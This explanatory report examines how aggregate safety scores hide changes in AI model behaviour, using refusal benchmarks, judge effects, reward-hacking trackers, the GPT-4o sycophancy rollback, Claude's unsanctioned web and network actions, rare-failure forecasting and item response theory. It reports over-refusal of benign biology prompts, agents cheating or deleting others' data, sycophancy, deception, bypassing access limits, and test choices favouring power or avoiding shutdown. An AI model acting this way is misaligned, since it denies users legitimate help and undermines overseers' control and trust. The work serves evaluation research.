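Prompts in different categories usually differ in wording and difficulty as well as in risk, so a gap between two categories can have several causes. Weidener and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of risk by writing 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. The prompts in a set describe the same kind of task but name different targets. In one set, the model has to design a protein that binds to a human protein in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use version. "Dual-use" describes research that could serve both beneficial and harmful purposes.

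In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues gave these 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each, and used judge models from other companies to label the answers. The share of clear refusals ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. They also wrote 15 prompts that every model should refuse, but three models failed to refuse them.

*RefusalBench*, a results page from Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company that ran the study, lists nine models that refused the clearly dangerous prompts at least 95% of the time. These nine would score almost the same on a benchmark with only dangerous prompts, but Grok 4.20 refused 3% of the benign prompts and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused 91%.

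### How Youden's J reorders the models

To measure how well a model tells dangerous requests from harmless ones, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests:

J = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused.

A model that refuses all dangerous prompts and no benign ones has a J of 1. A model that refuses either everything or nothing has a J of 0. Unlike the overall refusal rate, J does not depend on how many prompts of each kind the test contains.

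The result does depend on which prompts count as dangerous. The paper's main version of J uses the dual-use prompts, while the results page uses the 15 prompts that every model should refuse. Here are six of the models, ordered by their overall refusal rate on the 141 matched prompts:

| Model | Benign | Dual-use | Overall | J, dual-use | J, clearly dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 95% | 95% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
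| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% | 91% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 100% | 75% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% | 46% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4% | 42% | 21% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 17% | 8% | 0.13 | 0.92 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate of the 19 models, but its rate barely differed between kinds of prompt. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by overall refusal rate but first by the paper's version of J.

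Gemini 3.1 Pro does poorly on one version and very well on the other, because it refused nearly all of the clearly dangerous prompts but answered most of the dual-use ones. Answering those is a fault only if a model should refuse dual-use requests. A protein that binds to a toxin could be a first step towards an antidote, so refusing to design one isn't obviously the safe choice. GPT-5.4 Mini's opposite result is harder to defend, because its two values of J imply that it refused 42% of the dual-use prompts but only about 10% of the clearly dangerous ones.

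J is itself an aggregate, and it gives equal weight to refusing benign prompts and answering dangerous ones. Calculated with the clearly dangerous prompts, J is 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.AI. Sonnet 4.6 refused all the dangerous prompts but also about a third of the benign ones. GLM-5 refused no benign prompts but answered about a quarter of the dangerous ones. Despite the similar scores, this difference would matter to a laboratory that needs help with routine work and to a regulator worried about biological weapons.

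J also can't detect a change in the answers a model gives when it doesn't refuse. Weidener and colleagues found that half of the 18 leading models they analysed often hedged but still partly helped with dual-use prompts. If an update made such a model's help much more detailed, its refusal rate and its J could both stay the same.

A second benchmark in biology suggests that J can even be negative. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes tests of AI agents on 61 routine research tasks and 46 invented tasks that conceal a biological hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Models often refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones. The comparison is less controlled than that of Weidener and colleagues, because the hazardous tasks were designed to look harmless. But if the refusal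 rate rose on a mixture of both kinds of task, an evaluator could not assume that the models had become better at stopping dangerous work.

### What happens when the judge changes

Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested how much a safety score depends on the judge and the prompts. They split each of five benchmarks of harmful requests into its prompts and its scorer, meaning the judge model with its instructions and scale. Each of 13 openly available models answered every prompt once, and all five scorers graded each answer, so differences between scorers can't come from random variation in the answers.

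The results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, were as follows:

| Scorer | What it looks for | Answers rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | about 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A high degree of help that violates policy | about 29% |
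| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

A developer who graded an old version of a model with HarmEval's scorer and a new one with JailbreakBench's would see the unsafe rate fall by about 23 points, even if both versions gave the same answers.

The scorers differ in more than strictness, since a difference in strictness alone would leave the models in the same order. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the 13 models from least to most safe under each combination of prompts and scorer, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it rated nearly everything unsafe. Models at the extremes mostly kept their places. Gemma-2-9B-IT always ranked among the three safest, and two models whose makers had deliberately removed their tendency to refuse always ranked among the four least safe. The three models whose ranks varied most had been fine-tuned for finance or medicine. One finance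 model's rank varied by nine places, and the other two models' ranks varied by six each.

This instability makes it hard to tell whether fine-tuning made a model less safe. The answer may depend on the benchmark, as it did when Rao and colleagues found little sign of emergent misalignment with StrongREJECT. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, the scorer seemed to matter more than the prompts. Changing the scorer produced a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points in a model's unsafe rate, compared with 9.9 points for changing the prompts. But the scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

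When they read the answers that caused the most disagreement, they found many that were neither plain refusals nor plain help. Some explained how criminals use data breaches without giving instructions, and some declined a request but then discussed the subject. An update that moves a model from short refusals to longer explanations could therefore change its score a lot under one scorer and very little under another. Judges also react to style. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a study in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

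Benchmarks can use the same category name for different things, so breaking results down by category does not solve this problem. For each harm category, Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the models separately on each benchmark and measured how well the rankings agreed. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. Privacy rankings agreed more closely with the same benchmark's rankings for other harms, with an average correlation of 0.69. Political campaigning and hate showed the same pattern. The analysis is exploratory, since it matched categories by their labels and covered only 13 models, but it suggests that evaluators tracking one category over time should keep both the prompts and the scorer fixed.

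They can't always do so, because judges are commercial products too. By 29 May 2026, RefusalBench had lost access to two of its three original judge models and had to replace them. A developer can guard against this by storing the old version's answers and having the new judges regrade them. If the scores of the stored answers change, that part of the difference comes from the change of judges.

### Successive versions of Claude Opus

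Most of the studies reported here test each model once. They show gaps between categories, languages and models far more often than they show shifts. RefusalBench is an exception, because it includes several successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus:

| Version | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 33% | 92% | 100% | 75% |
| Opus 4.6 | 33% | 91% | 100% | 75% |
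| Opus 4.7 | 77% | 96% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.8 | 57% | 93% | 100% | 83% |

Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the overall refusal rate rose by 16 points, almost entirely because of over-refusal. Refusals of benign prompts rose by 44 points, and because each kind of prompt makes up a third of the test, that rise accounts for nearly 15 of the 16 points. The average therefore made the increase in over-refusal look about a third as large as it was. It could also be mistaken for greater caution about dangerous biology, although Opus 4.6 already refused practically all the dual-use prompts.

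Chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if a model's five answers to each prompt were always the same, so that the 47 benign prompts provided just 47 independent observations, the standard error of each rate would be only six or seven percentage points. Weidener and colleagues note that the J of Opus 4.7 was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, with no improvement on dual-use prompts. It is unfair to criticise the lack of improvement, because the rate on dual-use prompts was already 100%.

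The change may not have happened in the model's weights. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models came with the same reason code, which suggests that a filter around the model, or a small set of standard replies, produced them. They also tested Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 in the same month, May 2026, so their results may not show how Anthropic's service treated the older versions when they first came out. A company can switch on a filter in a moment, so an abrupt change in refusals can affect biologists who use the service without showing that training changed the model abruptly.

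The timing of refusals can help show where they come from. LatchBio found that most of Claude Fable 5.1's refusals on biosecurity tests came almost instantly, which suggests that a filter checks the request before the model starts. On LatchBio's other biology tests, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis.

Results also varied with the software harness around the model. On one of these other tests, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's own Claude Code. The earlier Claude Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on such tests. Comparing the two models in only one harness would therefore be misleading about how refusals had changed.

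Standing instructions can have an even larger effect. In their main test, Weidener and colleagues told every model that it was a helpful assistant for computational biology. When they varied these instructions for five models on 36 of the prompts, the refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. These three had refused almost nothing in the main test, so an operator who rewrites a model's instructions could cause a large jump in refusals without changing the model.

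Refusals of benign prompts fell from 77% for Opus 4.7 to 57% for Opus 4.8, but this comparison is less reliable because the judges also changed. If Opus 4.8's refusals were as uniform as those of earlier versions, judges had little room to disagree about them, and most of the fall is probably real. Grading Opus 4.7's stored answers with the new judges would show whether it is.

The UK government's AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks in simulated security tests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A higher overall rate does not show which kinds of attack became more common.

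### One cheating rate for 25 scenarios

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and the tracker's measure of cheating by agents raises the same problem. Its main figure for reward hacking is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using.

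Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have an average cheating rate of 4.1% across 25 equally weighted scenarios. A model with an average of 4% could cheat in 4% of runs in every scenario, or it could always cheat in one scenario and never in the other 24. Two models with the same average could also cheat in entirely different scenarios. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but this describes the uncertainty of the average, not how the cheating is spread over the scenarios.

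The average limits how high the cheating rate can be in any single scenario. If the mean over 25 equally weighted scenarios is m, the rate in the worst one can't exceed 25m. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least, m is 0.8%, so its measured rate was at most about 20% in any scenario. For the two Claude models, 25m is more than 100%, so the average sets no limit on the worst scenario. It still rules out frequent cheating across many scenarios, because if a model's average is 4.1%, it can't have cheated in half or more of its runs in more than two scenarios.

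The same arithmetic applies to changes between versions. Claude Opus 5 had a cheating rate of 14.1%, ten points higher than Opus 5.5. The rate could have fallen by ten points in every scenario, or Opus 5.5 could have stopped cheating altogether in two or three scenarios where Opus 5 always cheated. In the second case, a developer would want to know what those scenarios had in common and whether the model still cheats on similar tasks outside the test.

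Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and each of the test's 11 environments. Those results can reveal cheating concentrated in one environment, but if an environment has several scenarios, its average may still hide a complete failure in one scenario when the model behaves well in the others. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from reading the tasks to work out what a cluster of failures has in common.

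Measured cheating rates also depend on how much of the cheating testers detect. AISI uses an automated monitor to find cheating in its own tests and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases. If a new version of a model replaces a familiar trick with one that the monitor often misses, the measured rate can fall even though the model cheats just as often.

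Adding more tests to the average would hide more differences in behaviour. Faisal notes that the models rank quite differently on Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to these attacks, although they cheated more often than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

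A company's risk depends on which tasks it gives the agent. If an agent cheats on 4% of tasks on average but always cheats when it has to free up storage, it will cheat on every task for a company that uses it only for that.

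## Deployed systems: the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and rare failures

Breaking a test down by category can't reveal a behaviour that none of the categories cover. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its flagship model in ChatGPT, after good results in tests and user trials. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

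### How the update passed its tests

Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI usually tests many small changes to a model separately, then combines them and evaluates the result. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

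Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also thought user ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Testing changes separately could miss their combined effect. Suppose an honest answer scores one point higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4 points. The honest answer is still 0.2 points ahead after any two changes, but after all three the flattering answer is 0.2 points ahead, and reinforcement learning starts to favour it. OpenAI's account doesn't give the size of each effect, so nobody outside the company can check whether the real changes combined in this way.

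OpenAI's offline tests of the combined model, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

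The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The change in behaviour was abrupt for users, but OpenAI's account does not establish whether sycophancy also rose abruptly during training.

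### Averaged away or never measured

One of two possible explanations for the good numbers is that averaging hid the shift. In that case, OpenAI could have found it by breaking down results it already had. For instance, a small rise in approval across most conversations could have offset a sharp fall in the few about personal problems, and separate figures for those few would have shown the fall.

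The other explanation is that OpenAI never measured sycophancy, in which case no breakdown of the scores would have helped. If people with personal problems enjoy the flattery, their approval rises too, and separate figures for their conversations would make the update look even better.

Much of the evidence favours this second explanation. OpenAI says it had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that reviews like OpenAI's involve hundreds of signals. He thinks OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it extended its tests.

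Averaging may still have contributed through the user trial. OpenAI judged the trial by aggregate measures, including ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. It later conceded that these measures gave too little detail about the model's sycophancy. Lambert wonders whether the new version was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only in personal reflection and debate. If so, the trial's results accurately reflected the average user's experience but hid the conversations where the model did harm.

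User trials have other limits that a finer breakdown can't remove. A rating records a user's reaction soon after reading an answer, so someone encouraged in a rash decision may give a thumbs-up and regret the decision a month later. OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The trial was also a poor independent check, because the developers had used the same kind of rating as a reward in training.

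Memory makes sycophancy harder to test for. OpenAI found that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert notes that testers looking for such cases before a release would have to invent users with realistic histories, and could never cover the full range of real users.

### Behaviour tests that can block a release

Before the update, OpenAI had used its tests for deception and hallucination (invented facts) more to track progress than to decide on launches. Afterwards it committed to treating these problems, along with unreliability and personality problems, as possible grounds for blocking a release. It said it would do so even if the only evidence was a rough measurement or testers' judgement, and even if user trials looked good. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

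In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because of the company's own behaviour tests. People expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

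The two cases differ in the evidence OpenAI had, as well as in its rules. In 2025, the scores were good and the only sign of a problem was some testers' vague unease, whereas in 2026 OpenAI had tests aimed at the behaviour in question. The cancellation therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would now stop a release because of testers' impressions alone. The deception was also common enough to appear in internal tests, and many harmful behaviours are much rarer.

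### One failure in 100,000 uses

Suppose a model fails badly once in every 100,000 uses. Its average success rate is 99.999%, and a test with 2,500 prompts has only a 2.5% chance of producing a failure. Testers would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) states that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. At one billion queries a day, this model would fail badly 10,000 times a day.

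A test without failures is therefore weak evidence of safety at this scale. If 2,500 independent prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.12%, which would still allow about 1.2 million failures in a billion queries.

A large change in the rate of a rare failure is just as hard to see. If a model answers a billion prompts a day and an update raises its failure rate from one in a million to one in 100,000, daily failures rise from 1,000 to 10,000, but the average success rate falls by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. A test that gave 2,500 prompts to each version would have a 97% chance of finding no failures in either. Daily failures can also rise tenfold without any change in the model if people use it ten times as much.

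Companies can monitor real use for failures that their tests missed. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that such monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of completions (the model's individual outputs) and attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01%. In a billion completions, that could still mean up to 2,000 cases of dishonesty and 100,000 attempts to get around restrictions. Monitoring also finds failures only after they have happened.

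### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate such risks before release. A query that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. They call the chance of a query producing harmful behaviour its "elicitation probability". Testers can measure it by sampling many answers to the query or, for a specific answer, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to it. They can then identify the queries that came closest to producing harmful behaviour, even if none did during the test.

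Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Using a result from the statistics of extreme values, Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. They fit the constants to the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities and extend the curve to larger n. Here is an invented example in which a test of 1,000 queries supplies the first two rows:

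| One query in | Has an elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in n reduces −ln Q(n) by a third. An average over the 1,000 test queries would be close to zero and would not show that Q(n) grows with n.

Harm can also come from many queries that are each very unlikely to cause it. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, by the same calculation as for pass@k.

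To test their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all seeking instructions for making it. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off, mainly where the probabilities were tiny. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries instead of only the most dangerous ones.

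In another experiment, they varied the standing instructions that a company might give a model and asked it to choose between two actions. One was misaligned: for instance, it would increase the model's own power or prevent its shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points on questions where no instructions in the test had made that choice the more likely one, which is where developers most need a forecast. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what a model does when it can act.

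The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, and real deployments are far larger than that. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble those in real use. That assumption would fail if attackers adapted their queries to the model, or if people started using the model for something new. The ten highest probabilities can vary a lot from one sample of queries to another, and a sample may contain nothing like the queries that cause the worst failures.

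A forecast applies to one version of a model, so developers would have to repeat the measurements after an update. If they used the same queries, they could detect a shift from a rise in the highest elicitation probabilities before any answer in the test was harmful. This would work only for behaviours they had already defined, so it would not have helped OpenAI in April 2025 unless someone had first decided to score sycophancy.

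### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic described several kinds of misbehaviour by Claude in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal use, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

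In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 18 July the model came across a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form saying it might have information about one of them. Filling in a form is harmless on many websites, so a score for completed tasks could have counted this one as a success. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October and has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

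Reports like these prove that a behaviour occurs, but not how often. To calculate a rate, we also need to know how many times the behaviour could have occurred, which is hard to define. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access found three of them, or one in 47,000. Anthropic later found the fourth in transcripts this search had missed, then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts may have offered no opportunity for such an incident. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, in which a configuration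 error had connected the models to the internet.

The rate can be far higher in a single setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 11% to 35%, and it applies only to that exercise under those conditions.

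The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company looks for them and what it chooses to publish. If companies report more incidents than the year before, their models may have become worse, or the companies may have searched more thoroughly.

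## Ways of choosing the groups

The way evaluators group their results affects which changes they find. They can define the groups before a test or use an algorithm to find groups in the results. Some statistical methods test for a shift without defining any groups.

### Groups fixed in advance

To use fixed groups, evaluators list the properties that might matter, such as harm category, language or context of use, then label every item and calculate a rate for each group. The results are easy to understand, and evaluators can compare them across model versions if the items stay the same. Michaelov and Arnett used fixed groups when they compared six sentence conditions and found sharp, opposite changes in verb agreement, but they expect suitable groups to be harder to define outside grammar.

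An item may also fit several groups. Reynolds points out that one attack on a model can combine a hidden command, a false claim of authority and a vague reference to "the above", so its category depends on the rules for borderline cases. If evaluators change those rules between versions, a category's refusal rate can jump even if the model's answers stay the same.

Sometimes only a combination of properties reveals a problem. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, describe the Gender Shades study of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women overall or darker-skinned people overall. But combining properties quickly increases the number of groups. Twenty harm categories, ten languages and five contexts of use make 1,000 groups, so a test with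 2,500 prompts averages 2.5 prompts per group. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox, lets users set a minimum group size and limit how many properties they combine. These limits make the results more reliable, but users can miss a shift in a rare combination.

### Hidden stratification

Fixed groups can't reveal a difference that nobody thought to label. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem in software that reads X-rays. In hidden stratification, a diagnosis covers several kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately, and the software may do much worse on some of them.

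Their most worrying example is a network that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. They scored it by how often it ranked a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.87 overall, but 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test already had a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition. The network scored 0.94 on patients with a drain and only 0.77 on those without one, who were still untreated and in the most danger.

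Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding such groups:

- **Labelling more groups in advance.** A radiologist sorted hip fractures by location and appearance. The software found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. This method takes a lot of expert time and still misses any group the expert doesn't think of.
- **Reading the errors.** A radiologist looked through the lung network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every case for drains to measure the difference. This takes less work, but a rare group may produce too few errors for anyone to notice a pattern.
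- **Clustering.** An algorithm grouped the X-rays by the network's internal activity, and the researchers compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the collapsed lungs in the first cluster and 84% in the second. On X-rays of bones and joints, however, the method barely separated the groups that the radiologist had identified.

*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter to doctors don't always match the information developers have recorded about patients and images. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a limitation of clustering a network's internal activity. Training teaches networks to ignore irrelevant differences between images, so the clusters may not separate images by such a difference, even when it causes errors.

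### Groups found from data

A clustering algorithm groups items that have similar lists of numbers, so the choice of numbers determines what kind of group it can find. Clustering on embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text, groups items about similar things. Clustering on records of which models failed each item groups items that are hard for the same models. Clustering on learning curves groups items that changed at the same time, which is closest to what someone looking for abrupt shifts wants, but it requires many checkpoints. Kangaslahti and colleagues warn that two unrelated skills can end up in one cluster if the model happens to learn them together. That was one reason they developed POLCA, which splits the loss on each token before clustering.

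In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) clustered tasks mainly by models' failures, with a small weight on each task's meaning. Saban collected the results of 18 models on 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed. A language model then named each of the 25 clusters from five typical examples. Most clusters mixed tasks from different benchmarks, such as those for general knowledge and programming.

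The number of clusters ranged from 8 to 25 as Saban changed the weight given to meaning relative to failures. Twelve of the models had no results for three of the benchmarks. Saban filled these gaps with each model's average, which may make tasks from those benchmarks look more alike than they are.

To check that the clusters were real, Saban shuffled each model's results among the tasks 1,000 times. The clusters always fitted the real results better than the shuffled ones. But the algorithm had chosen the clusters to fit the real results, so this would probably have happened even if those results had been random. A fairer check would repeat the clustering on each shuffled table, but Saban decided against this because of the computing time.

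Someone also has to work out what the items in a cluster have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people do this. The researchers showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a network often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or a train. The students described where they thought the network did badly, for example "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then found other photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that object overall.

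Of the 136 descriptions that the researchers could check, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for groups from one clustering algorithm, 49% for groups from another and 35% for random collections of the network's mistakes. Only the first algorithm was significantly better than the random collections. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group were correct no more often than others. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithms look for errors. If a network misses 15 giraffes in shade and finds 200 others in shade, an algorithm may show only the 15. Three students described each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups. A description of a discovered group is therefore a hypothesis, which evaluators should test on new items.

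Evaluators can combine the two approaches. *CRAFT* (2026) looks for clusters only within a benchmark's existing categories, which makes the clusters easier to interpret but rules out finding a weakness that several categories share. *SkillEval* (2026) allows clusters that span categories. Its cluster for the quadratic formula contains 451 items. Most are algebra problems from a mathematics benchmark, but 20 come from a science benchmark and also require algebra.

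### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory to work out what a test measures from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the probability that model m passes item j is

P(pass) = σ(a_j(θ_m − b_j)),

where θ_m is the model's ability, b_j is the item's difficulty, and a_j is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. σ is the same S-shaped function as before. If a_j = 2 and b_j = 0, a model with an ability of 1 passes 88% of the time and a model with an ability of −1 passes 12% of the time. Epoch AI's index applies the same formula to whole benchmarks.

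The formula assumes that all items depend on one ability. Suppose instead that half of the items depend on one ability and half on another, all with the values above. A model with abilities of 1 and −1 passes 88% of the first half and 12% of the second. If its abilities changed to −1 and 1, the two pass rates would swap, but its safety score would stay at 50%. Researchers can detect this structure by checking whether several abilities predict the results better than one.

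Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, did this for eight safety benchmarks. They collected answers from up to 192 models and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that could explain the correlations between the eight abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors after the benchmarks that depended on them:

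| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusals, tended to do badly on it, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. An average of the three benchmarks can therefore stay about the same when an update makes a model stricter. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score removes this cancellation, but the average then measures strictness, and a higher value does not necessarily mean a safer model.

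Some statistical criteria supported three factors and others two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard only the finding that there are at least two as robust.

A single benchmark can also combine several abilities. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. They hid a fifth of the results and compared how well different versions of the theory predicted them:

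| Abilities assumed | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| One (best version) | 0.322 |
| Three, by type of request (direct, within a longer context, copyright) | 0.258 |
| Seven, by topic of harm | 0.255 |

One ability was clearly too few, but two different groupings did almost equally well, so we can't tell from the data which set of groups is correct. Stewart and colleagues think copyright items differ from the rest because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. Even without those items, separate abilities for direct and contextual requests predicted the results better than a single one. The HarmBench ability that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used in their factor analysis may therefore also combine more than one ability. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) reports a similar mixture in the benchmark WildJailbreak, where results on harmful prompts are more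 closely associated with safety and results on harmless ones with general reasoning.

Item response theory requires item-level results from many models, and its factors describe how those models differ. Researchers remove items that every model answers the same way, because those items contain no information about the differences. If an update introduces a behaviour that no earlier model had, no factor will represent it.

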